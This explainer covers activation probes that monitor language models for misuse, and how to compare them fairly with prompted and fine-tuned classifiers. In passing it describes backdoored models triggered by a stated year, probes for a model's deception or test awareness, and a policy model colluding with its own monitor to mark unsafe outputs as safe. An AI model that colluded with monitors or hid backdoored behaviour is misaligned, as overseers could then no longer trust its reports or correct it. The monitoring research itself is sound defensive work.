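# Baselines for activation probes: how to compare a probe with a fine-tuned or prompted classifier

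## What a probe is, and why its score needs a baseline

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and gives a score for some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or whether the model's own answer is false. Companies that serve language models to the public want such scores because their staff cannot read every conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind came to run such probes on Gemini, its main language model, to catch misuse.

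The same company could instead prompt a language model to say whether a conversation is harmful, or fine-tune one on labelled examples to classify conversations. These alternatives are the baselines, and a probe's score means little without their scores on the same conversations.

### The policy and its monitors

Researchers who work on monitoring call the deployed language model the policy. The policy processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) monitors Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. A conversation of 500 tokens produces 500 of these vectors at every layer.

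A monitor is any system that gives a conversation or an action a score for some unwanted property. The simplest probe is a linear one, which computes

score = σ( w · pool(h₁, …, h_T) + b )

Here h₁ to h_T are the activations of the T tokens at one chosen layer, and the pooling function combines them into a single vector. The probe multiplies each number in that vector by the corresponding weight in w, then adds up the products and a constant b. It passes the sum through the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to get a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the policy frozen. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 trained parameters, compared with the model's 70 billion.

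Mean pooling averages the activations of all the tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the activation of the final token, which the model computes after processing all the earlier tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, using a second trained vector to compute the weights from the activations, so a few informative tokens can dominate the score.

A probe's performance can depend heavily on how it pools activations across tokens. When Kramár and colleagues trained a mean-pooled linear probe on short prompts, it missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99% of the attacks placed inside long stretches of computer code. Averaging over that many tokens dilutes the signal from the few that matter. An attention probe trained on the same short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks, while one also trained on long prompts missed about 1%. So a researcher who tries only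 one design and finds that it loses to a baseline may not have learned much about probes in general.

A prompted classifier is a language model prompted to detect whether a text has the property, without any change to its weights. The model can be the policy itself or a separate, smaller one. Its output can be a score rather than a yes or no. For example, McKenzie and colleagues gave each model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed a score from their relative probabilities.

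A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that has been trained further, on labelled examples, to output a classification. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer, which converts activations into words, with a linear classification head and trained the whole network. The head does much the same job as a linear probe, but training can also change the activations that the head receives, whereas a probe can only use the activations the policy already computes.

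The probe has an advantage in that it needs almost no extra compute, because the policy already produced the activations while answering the user.

### A measuring instrument or a monitor

Researchers first used probes to study models, not for monitoring. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys work in which researchers trained small classifiers on the activations of translation systems and other language models. They wanted to find out whether those activations contained grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, and had no interest in the resulting taggers themselves.

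Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks, "What should we compare it to?" For this use of a probe, the main worry is that the classifier learns the task from its training labels alone, so that its accuracy describes the classifier and not the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always carry tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. A probe can only get them right by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

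On real parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network reached 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe fell to 71.2%, but the network only fell to 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain.

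Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents it as the check on high probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to test for a particular shortcut. Its probes were meant to distinguish useful from useless states in a chain of reasoning, but a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. On average, the real probes' AUROC (explained below) was 0.28 higher than the controls' for one model and 0.26 higher for another.

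Belinkov lists other controls for probes used as measurements. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, since even random features carry a good deal of information about the input. Another is to measure how short a description of the labels becomes once the activations are known. A third is to alter the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This helps test whether the model uses the information, since a probe shows only that it is present.

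Without controls, a probe can easily measure the wrong thing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real use. The standard probe detected the prompt's format instead, labelling more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when they were formatted like a benchmark.

An operator deciding whether to deploy a probe has a different problem. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes an ordinary classifier, which has to perform well on real-world data, from a probing classifier, which serves to quantify how easily one can decode a property from a model's representations. A deployed probe is an ordinary classifier. If it catches attacks, its operator has no reason to mind that the probe does some of the computation itself. The strongest probes that Kramár and colleagues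 built first run the activations through a small neural network, which greatly reduced selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's work. But even a highly selective probe is a poor choice if asking a language model a plain question catches more attacks at an acceptable price.

Shortcuts also hurt probes used as monitors, where they show up as failures on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests scored 99.6% on data like its training set and 29.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. A prompted or fine-tuned classifier may have a similar drop or a smaller one, and the only way to find out is to run it on the same data. This comparison matters when probes are used for monitoring, which is the focus from here on.

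### How to score a monitor

An operator turns a monitor's scores into decisions by picking a threshold and flagging every conversation that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful conversations that are flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold and doesn't depend on how rare harm is, so it is convenient for comparing results across datasets. Both properties are drawbacks in a metric used to decide whether to deploy a probe.

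Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful. The operator sets the monitor's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate, so it wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. If its TPR is 43%, it catches 43 harmful conversations, and about one flag in 234 is correct. Raising the TPR to 55% at the same false-positive rate would catch 12 more, and about one flag in 183 would be correct.

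These two catch rates come from the best probe and the best language-model baseline in the high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Their test sets held equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. With 1,000 of each, the 43% monitor would make 430 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. In the imagined traffic, 0.4% of the same monitor's flags would be right at the same threshold, solely because harm is rarer there.

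Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that blocks users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers so that they refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic, which would be 500 flags in the imagined million. Kramár and colleagues also prioritized avoiding false alarms, weighting one on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack in their error measure.

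The AUROC barely reflects performance at false-positive rates below 1%. These rates take up one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so a monitor's performance there can change the total by at most 0.01. Two hypothetical monitors illustrate the problem. Monitor A ranks 90% of harmful conversations above every harmless one and scores the remaining 10% no better than chance. Monitor B ranks every harmful conversation above 95% of the harmless ones and below the other 5%, which might be questions from security professionals.

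| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 90% | 0% |
| Harmful conversations caught, out of 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Log-space AUROC (0.1% to 10% FPR) | 0.90 | 0.15 |

To catch anything at all, the operator of monitor B must accept about 50,000 false alarms a day.

The TPR at a fixed FPR exposes the difference, but it can depend on a handful of examples. In a test set with 1,000 harmless examples, the ten that score highest determine the 1% threshold, so a few odd or mislabelled items among them can shift the result. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, consider the single-point figure too noisy for this reason and use a log-space AUROC instead. They space the false-positive rates logarithmically from 0.1% to 10% and take the area under the curve over that range. Rates from 0.1% to 1% then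 count as much as rates from 1% to 10%, and rates above 10% are excluded. The values in the table assume a scale on which a perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.02, rather than the 0.5 it gets on an ordinary AUROC.

### What 0.95 leaves out

Even with a better metric, an operator can't judge whether a probe was worth building without knowing how hard the task was. A post by Anthropic on "defection probes" shows how easy a task can be. The company had trained models to misbehave whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. To detect this, the researchers took the difference between a model's activations on just two texts. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Scoring new prompts along that direction gave an AUROC of 99.3%.

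They then tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best reached 95.3%. Finding the best one required the test labels, so this isn't a way to build a monitor. But it shows that a direction can score 95% on this task without being fitted to any data. The method found nothing in the same base model without the special training, and the researchers suspected that the way they inserted the trigger had made the signal unusually strong.

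A probe's measured gain also depends on the baseline. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether an intervention, such as a hint from the user, had changed a model's answer. Their monitors are small sets of added weights that work on the model's frozen internal state, so they are more powerful than a linear probe. Across four models, they reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Asking the model directly, without this training, gave 0.64 to 0.80. A third method, which needed neither a trained monitor nor a question, used only the margin by which the model had preferred one answer over the other, and it gave 0.92 to 0.96. The trained monitors therefore gained 0.17 to 0.32 over asking the model, but only 0.01 to 0.05 over using the margin.

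## Choosing the baseline by the labels you have

The right baseline for a probe depends mainly on how many labels you have and where they came from. Someone with 500 labelled conversations could train a probe on them, fine-tune a language model on them, or put a few of them in a prompt. A fair comparison gives every method the same label budget, which is the number and kind of labelled examples it may use for training and for tuning, such as choosing the probe's layer or the wording of a prompt.

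The rule has four cases:

- With no labels, the baseline is the policy itself, prompted with a description of the property.
- With many labels from deployment, it is the policy fine-tuned on the same labels that train the probe.
- With a handful of labels from deployment, run both of these, and also try few-shot prompting, which puts the labelled examples and their answers into the prompt.
- With only synthetic labels, on examples that a language model wrote to order, run both and test every monitor on real data.

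You cannot train an ordinary probe without labels, so the prompted policy is the baseline that a later probe has to outperform to justify the labelling. Anthropic's defection probe comes close to this case because it needed only two short texts, and the natural baseline for it is a plain question to the same model.

The best baseline is hardest to predict when you have only a handful of labels. A model with billions of parameters may only memorise the labelled examples if you fine-tune it on ten of them, and a plain prompt doesn't use them. Another candidate is prompted probing, where you ask the model the classification question and then train a probe on the activations at the end of the question. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found it more accurate than probing without the question.

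Classifiers trained on synthetic labels should be compared on real data, because synthetic text can be too easy to classify. McKenzie and colleagues trained high-stakes probes on synthetic conversations. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic conversations, but about 0.916 on real and otherwise unfamiliar ones. A test on which a probe scores 0.99 is of little use for comparing it with other classifiers.

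How many labels count as "many" depends on the property. The experiments in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cut the training set from 590 synthetic examples to 80. On Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, this lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for probes of harmful and high-stakes text, but by up to 0.21 for probes of a concept labelled "instruction". With 80 real examples, the probes scored lower than with the largest available set, by 0.02 for harmful text, 0.06 for high-stakes text and 0.18 for "instruction". An operator can check whether there are enough labels by training on half of them and then on all. If the score is still rising, it is safer to treat the labels as a handful and run both baselines.

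### The argument for fine-tuning the policy

The case for the fine-tuned policy as the baseline rests on a simple piece of mathematics. Let θ₀ be the policy's original weights, and let h(x; θ) be the pooled activations that the network computes for a text x when its weights are θ. Then the two classifiers are

probe: σ( w · h(x; θ₀) + b ), where training chooses w and b

fine-tuned policy: σ( w · h(x; θ) + b ), where training chooses w, b and θ

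Setting θ to θ₀ in the second line gives back the first. Every probe is therefore one of the classifiers that fine-tuning could have found, and the best achievable training losses must satisfy

min over w, b, θ of the loss ≤ min over w, b of the loss at θ₀

This assumes that both classifiers read the same layer and pool tokens the same way. The classification head usually sits at the end of the network, while the probe reads a middle layer, but a researcher who wants an exact match can cut the network off at the probe's layer.

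The fine-tuned policy therefore has the same labels and the same network as the probe, and more freedom to fit. If the probe still wins, there are only a few possible reasons. Fine-tuning may have overfitted to accidental features of the training examples. The probe may transfer better to new kinds of text. It may use less compute, with equal or slightly lower accuracy. Or the researchers may have tuned the baseline badly, in which case an operator can't learn anything about probes from the result.

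Bad tuning can easily decide a comparison. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, its AUROC on one development set was below 0.7 with 256 examples per weight update and about 0.9 with 8. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Full fine-tuning scored higher by 2 to 3 percentage points when the learning rates were fixed in advance. On one of the two architectures, that lead disappeared when the same search chose the learning rate for both methods.

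### Does more freedom give better results?

The inequality above is about training loss, but an operator cares about how the monitor performs on conversations it has never seen. More freedom may help or hurt that performance.

Fine-tuning seems to help when test data resemble training data. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B and fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, using examples from the same collection of prompts and responses. They tested both on new responses from the 32B model. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 and the fine-tuned model 0.995. With thresholds set on a calibration set to target a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 89.6% of the harmful responses and flagged 3.9% of the safe ones, while the fine-tuned model caught 92.8% and flagged 0.2%.

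Cunningham and colleagues found similar evidence in their work on representation re-use. They retrained only the policy's final layer, which has more trainable parameters than a linear probe but far fewer than full fine-tuning. This outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the policy's size, while linear probes on the same policy only matched a classifier 2% of its size.

The ranking changed when Guan and colleagues scored responses while the model was still writing them. Their best probe for this task, which takes the highest average over a sliding window of tokens, flagged 91.3% of harmful responses and 1.7% of safe ones. The fine-tuned model flagged 57.5% and 16.3%. A plausible reason is that the training examples were complete responses, so the fine-tuned model had not learned to judge partial ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text classifier built for this task, flagged 94.8% of harmful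 responses and 5.8% of safe ones. Since a classifier that reads only text can also do well, the probe's advantage over the fine-tuned model is hard to attribute to access to activations alone.

Alderete and colleagues found a sharper reversal when they compared models of 400 million parameters, fine-tuned on 29,095 labelled prompts, with a prompted model of 8 billion. Every fine-tuned model did better than the prompted model on test prompts from the same source as the training data. On adversarial jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the fine-tuned models trailed the prompted model by 8 to 23 percentage points. The fine-tuned models also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model.

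The prompted model was 20 times larger, so this experiment can't separate the effects of training and size. But it does show that a baseline that does better on familiar data can do much worse elsewhere. Probes also learn from training examples and may pick up the same shortcuts. The prompted policy could therefore well outperform both the probe and the fine-tuned classifier under distribution shift, so an operator with only synthetic labels needs both the prompted and fine-tuned baselines.

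None of these experiments strictly tests the more-freedom argument, because none fully fine-tunes the policy that the probe reads. Guan and colleagues compared a 7B baseline with probes on a 32B model. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 12B parameters, but technical limitations kept them from fine-tuning their 70B policy. A smaller model may be unable to reproduce a larger model's activations, so the inequality may not hold. This makes the 7B model's win on complete responses more impressive, and a probe's win over a small fine-tuned model weaker evidence than it looks.

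### Trained probes against untrained prompts

Using unequal numbers of labels can favour either the probe or the baseline. A classifier trained on 10,000 labels has an unfair advantage over a probe trained on 100. The opposite mistake, common in work on probes, is to compare a trained probe with a prompt that nobody has trained or adapted.

The appendix of *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares probes trained on WildGuardMix, a set of labelled safety examples, with three prompted commercial language models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini). The probes, one of which has just 5,377 parameters, outperformed all three models on the WildGuardMix test set. The paper acknowledges that the language models were not fine-tuned for this kind of data and that little work went into the prompt. WildGuardMix has its own conventions about what counts as harmful, which the probes could learn from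 the labels but the prompted models had to guess. The result may therefore reflect the value of the labels as much as the value of activations.

Kramár and colleagues put more work into their prompted baselines, trying eight prompts besides their standard one, but found no significant improvement. Their probes were still trained on labelled attacks and had a threshold chosen on validation data, while the Gemini models gave a yes-or-no answer with no threshold to adjust. The best probes performed about as well as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This result is good evidence for a company deciding whether to replace a prompted monitor with a cheaper one. But the comparison didn't include a language model fine-tuned on the same attacks, so it can't show that a probe is the best use of the labels.

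The right baseline therefore also depends on what someone claims for the probe:

| Claim about the probe | Baseline it has to beat | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| "Best detector given labels" | The policy fine-tuned on the same labels | Label budget and tuning effort |
| "Works without labels" | The prompted policy | No labels for either side, even to choose a prompt, layer or threshold |
| "Cheapest adequate monitor" | The cheapest prompted or fine-tuned model that catches enough | The required TPR and the permitted FPR |
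| "Sees what the text does not show" | The best text-only monitor with the same labels, and the policy's own answer when asked | Label budget and transcript |
| "Improves the system" | The best system without the probe | Total cost |

A text-only monitor sees the transcript but not the policy's activations.

The same results can support one of these claims and refute another. The probe with an AUROC of 0.982 was not the best detector in its comparison, but an operator who needed only 0.97 could reasonably pick it as the cheapest adequate one.

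### High-stakes conversations: the evidence in full

McKenzie and colleagues worked through several of the label cases in turn. They wanted to flag high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to significant real-world harm. They began with only synthetic labels. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then messages that people in those situations might send. The messages were in four languages and varied in tone, style and length.

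GPT-4o also labelled the messages, rating the stakes from 1 to 10 and its confidence in each rating. The researchers discarded ambiguous messages, with stakes ratings from 4 to 7, and those with low confidence. They then removed messages in which a single word, such as "trivial", revealed the label. About 8,000 messages remained.

The researchers used six existing datasets for testing: conversations containing harmful requests, exchanges in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases. To check these labels, team members rated 20 samples from each dataset. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of the labels and with each other on 77.6%.

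Dropping ambiguous cases makes the test easier than real traffic for every monitor. Using GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data favours the trained monitors, since they could learn from 8,000 examples how GPT-4o applies the term "high-stakes", while a prompted model had only the term itself. The researchers suggest that differing interpretations of the concept partly explain why two larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did not beat their best prompted baseline.

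The probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers chose this layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training probes on part of the synthetic data and testing them on the rest. The best probes had a higher mean AUROC across the six datasets than all the 1B models, prompted or fine-tuned, and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. They had a lower mean AUROC than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

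With the same synthetic labels, one fine-tuned model did better than the probe and a larger one did worse. The fine-tuned models' results varied considerably between random seeds, and the researchers suspect they didn't tune Gemma-3-12B well enough. With less training data, the probes also learned more efficiently than the fine-tuned 8B model, which would fit with overfitting in that model. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of poor tuning from those of poor transfer.

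The comparison with the policy's own prompted answer is easier to interpret. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the policy itself, caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best probe caught 43%. An operator who had no deployment labels and cared only about accuracy would therefore have done better by prompting the model than by using a probe. The probes look more useful at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, where an alarm only makes another monitor check the conversation more closely.

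The average also hides large differences between datasets. On the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every baseline except the prompted 70B model. On the mental health posts, they did worse than nearly every baseline, and the researchers could not explain why. The researchers had no development data for either dataset, so these are the strictest tests in the study. The labels for the provocative prompts are also the least certain, since human raters agreed with each other on only 58% of them.

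The team then gave the probes some labelled deployment examples from the development halves of the other four datasets. In a summary of their work, McKenzie and colleagues report that mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 examples, and to more than 0.97 with 256. They conclude that the probe then outperformed all the baselines, including the prompted 70B model.

None of the fine-tuned baselines received these examples. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that future work could check whether probes or full language models gain more from them. By the rule above, a probe that uses 256 deployment labels should be compared with a language model fine-tuned on the same 256, ideally the policy itself. The experiment shows that a few hundred real labels help a probe a lot, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether a probe is the best way to use them.

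The prompted baseline used some labels, since the researchers used the development sets (1,908 examples in all) to pick the best of four prompt templates for each model. But picking one of four templates extracts far less information from those labels than training does.

The size of the improved probe's lead is also unclear. The appendices give two different mean AUROCs over the six datasets for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970. If the lower figure is right, the probe needed only 32 deployment examples to overtake it. If the higher figure is right, the probe needed far more, and its lead at 256 examples may be tiny. Both comparisons are approximate because the improved probes' figures cover only the four datasets with development data.

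### Training on one to ten positive examples

Operators who look for a rare behaviour, such as deliberate deception by the policy, may have thousands of ordinary examples and only a few of the behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how best to train a probe on such data in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from FAR.AI.

They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. For each task, they used 1 to 10 positives with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. TPR at 1% FPR rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

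The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR at 1% FPR by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 with generated spam made the average probe worse, probably because it started to learn the style of the generated emails.

The extra negatives didn't clearly help under distribution shift. When the researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages, training with 1 to 10 positives and all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 over balanced training but lowered TPR at 1% FPR by 3.1 points.

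This advice is useful to someone who has already decided to train a probe, but the study has no prompted or fine-tuned baseline to help with that decision. The spam data could not have provided a fair one. The researchers wanted to test probes only on emails that Gemma could classify correctly, so they asked it about each email with a few-shot prompt. They kept a spam email only if Gemma scored "Yes" above "No", and a legitimate one only if it scored "No" higher. On the remaining emails, the same prompt would rank every spam email above every legitimate one, so its AUROC would be exactly 1 and no probe could beat it. The honesty task avoids this problem because its correct labels depend on what the model believes.

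A fair test with few positives would give every method the same help. The few-shot prompt would contain the real positives, and fine-tuning would use the same surplus of negatives and the same generated examples as the probe. The operator would also need more positives for testing. With ten in the test set, each missed case lowers the TPR by 10 percentage points, so chance will often determine which of two reasonable monitors scores higher.

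### Engels's four exceptions

Josh Engels, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's interpretability team who helped build the Gemini probes, thinks a language model is usually a better choice than a probe for classification. Writing in a personal capacity, he lists four situations in which a probe may be better.

One is efficiency, since a probe on the policy's own activations is very fast and needs very little compute. Another is safety. When the question is whether a model is deceiving its users or recognises that it is being tested, its answer may not be trustworthy, and its activations might help. The third, which he calls elicitation, is that the model may have the relevant knowledge but nobody can find a prompt that produces it in the desired form. The probe's training examples can then specify what the operator wants. The last is calibration, where the model has the knowledge but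 reports its confidence poorly when asked.

Elicitation and calibration are good reasons to prefer a probe to a prompted classifier, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to a fine-tuned one. The examples used to train a probe on what the operator means by "high-stakes" can also be used to fine-tune a classifier, both to learn that meaning and to give better confidence scores. Once there are enough labels to train a good probe, its advantages over a prompt in elicitation and calibration come mostly from the labels.

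Efficiency can still justify a probe when the baseline is a fine-tuned model, because running a fine-tuned copy of the policy on a conversation takes about as much compute as the policy uses to read it. But the probe has to improve on the smallest language model that would be good enough, which may be far smaller than the policy. In work by Cunningham and colleagues, linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the policy's size, so the realistic saving was the compute needed to run that small classifier.

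Labels are least likely to remove the exception for safety, because an operator who can't trust the model's answers may also struggle to find out which of them were deceptive. A separate language model can still read the transcript and serve as a baseline, and the probe has to detect something that this second model misses.

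## Building a strong prompted baseline

A prompted classifier needs no labels and no training, so a researcher can build one in an afternoon. A baseline built that quickly is often weaker than it could be, which makes the probe look better than it is. To build a good one, the researcher has to choose a model, write the question carefully and turn the answer into a score.

### Choosing the model

The policy is a good first choice for the prompted classifier, because the probe reads the policy's activations and so both methods draw on the same model's knowledge. If a probe beats a well-prompted policy, the extra accuracy must come from the labels or from information that the policy computes but doesn't use in its answer. A smaller model is a better comparison when the argument for the probe is that it takes little compute. A stronger model shows whether the text alone contains enough information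 to classify it.

Trying several models is worthwhile, since the largest isn't always the best. In the cyberattack tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, and the smaller Flash Lite 3.71%. The probe they selected for further experiments had 2.64%. A researcher who had prompted only Flash Lite would have concluded that the probe was clearly better than prompting.

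A policy may be an unreliable judge of its own misconduct. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitor might collude with the policy and label unsafe outputs as safe, especially if the two share weights. The monitoring question could itself trigger the collusion. An ordinary probe doesn't require a monitoring question, so it can't trigger collusion this way.

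### Writing the question

The prompt should contain the definition that the labellers used, since a prompted model can't learn their conventions from labels. For harassment, the prompt might need to specify whether an insult quoted in a news report counts. If the labellers worked from written guidelines, the simplest approach is to paste these into the prompt, including the exclusions.

It also helps to ask about one thing at a time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that detect or control concepts in language models. For the control task, the researchers needed a judge to rate whether a response both followed an instruction and expressed a given concept. When they asked for a single rating, the judge usually ignored a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction, so they used separate questions.

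The question can go before the text, after it, or in both places. Language models process text from left to right, so a question at the start can influence the activations of every later token. A question at the end can't change the text's activations, but the model can still use them when it answers. Tillman and Mossing compared a template that named the category before and after the passage with one that named it only afterwards. For prompted probing, the second template worked almost as well. It also saves compute, because an operator can process a passage once and then ask about violence, harassment and other categories.

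The prompt also has to separate the conversation from the question. Otherwise the model may reply to the last message or follow an instruction inside the conversation. Tillman and Mossing rewrote each conversation as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, placed it inside a single message and marked where it ended. This kind of rewriting seems to lose little information. When Oldfield and colleagues put the whole conversation into one quoted message, the AUROC of their trained monitors fell by only about 0.01.

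### Turning the answer into a score

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. If the model has to answer "Yes" or "No", the difference between their logits makes a good score:

s = z(Yes) − z(No)

Passing s through the sigmoid gives P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), the probability of "Yes" when those are the only two options. The sigmoid preserves order, so s and this probability rank texts identically and have the same AUROC.

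Labels of more than one token need a slightly more general score. For two continuations a and b of a prompt x, such as "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", it is

s = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x)

where each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of the continuation. McKenzie and colleagues scored their prompted models in this way. With one-token labels, the formula reduces to the difference in logits.

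Many researchers record only the answer itself, which makes it impossible to set a chosen false-positive rate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful conversations, and the model answers "Yes" to 30 of the harmless ones and 80 of the harmful ones. Its false-positive rate is 3%, and the operator wants 1%. With bare answers, the operator can flag every "Yes", everything or nothing. Discarding two thirds of the flags at random would bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, but would also reduce the catch from 80 to about 27. With logits, the operator can raise the threshold instead:

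| Flag if s is above | Harmless flagged, out of 1,000 | Harmful flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as answering "Yes") | 30 | 80 |
| 1 | 18 | 74 |
| 2 | 10 | 66 |
| 3 | 4 | 51 |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the same model with the same prompt now detects 66 harmful conversations instead of 27. Using only yes-or-no answers also lowers the AUROC. If ties count as half, the AUROC of a yes-or-no classifier is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, which is 0.885 here, regardless of how well the hidden logits rank the conversations.

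Gemini Flash and Pro are hard to compare without continuous scores, because we can't set them to the same false-positive rate. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless cybersecurity questions that looked like attacks, and Pro flagged 6.7%. On attacks rewritten as innocent-looking stories, Flash missed 20.7% and Pro missed 33.9%. Pro may be worse at recognising these attacks, or it may just require more evidence before answering "Yes".

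A third option is to ask the model for a rating, for example from 0 to 100. This works even when a company's interface returns only text, but models tend to repeat a few numbers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tested ratings on nine safety datasets with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. With reasoning turned off, the probabilities of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" gave an average TPR of 30.6% at 1% FPR. Using the model's stated confidence instead gave an average TPR of 10.0%, and zero on five of the nine datasets. On those five, more than 1% of the safe texts were rated at least as high as the highest-rated unsafe text.

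The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so the researchers attribute the difference to the coarse ratings. An operator who can't see token probabilities can reduce this problem by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers. Ten yes-or-no answers give 11 possible scores instead of two.

### Tuning the wording

Researchers should choose the prompt on development data, just as they choose a probe's layer. Picking the prompt with the best test score would give the baseline an unfair advantage. They should also use development data to choose how many examples to include in the prompt, with zero as one option.

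The search for a prompt should also be about as thorough as the search for a probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, but they tried just nine detection prompts. They had used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt for writing jailbreaks, so they could also have used it on the detection prompt. It might not have helped much, since the alternative prompts they tried hadn't helped much either.

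A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a classifier's true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts, this raised TPR at 1% FPR from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, both reasoning models that reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the instruction had a smaller effect or none.

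### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers often makes it more accurate, though not necessarily better at a strict threshold. Wu and colleagues had their judge write a short explanation before each rating because this worked significantly better than asking for the rating directly.

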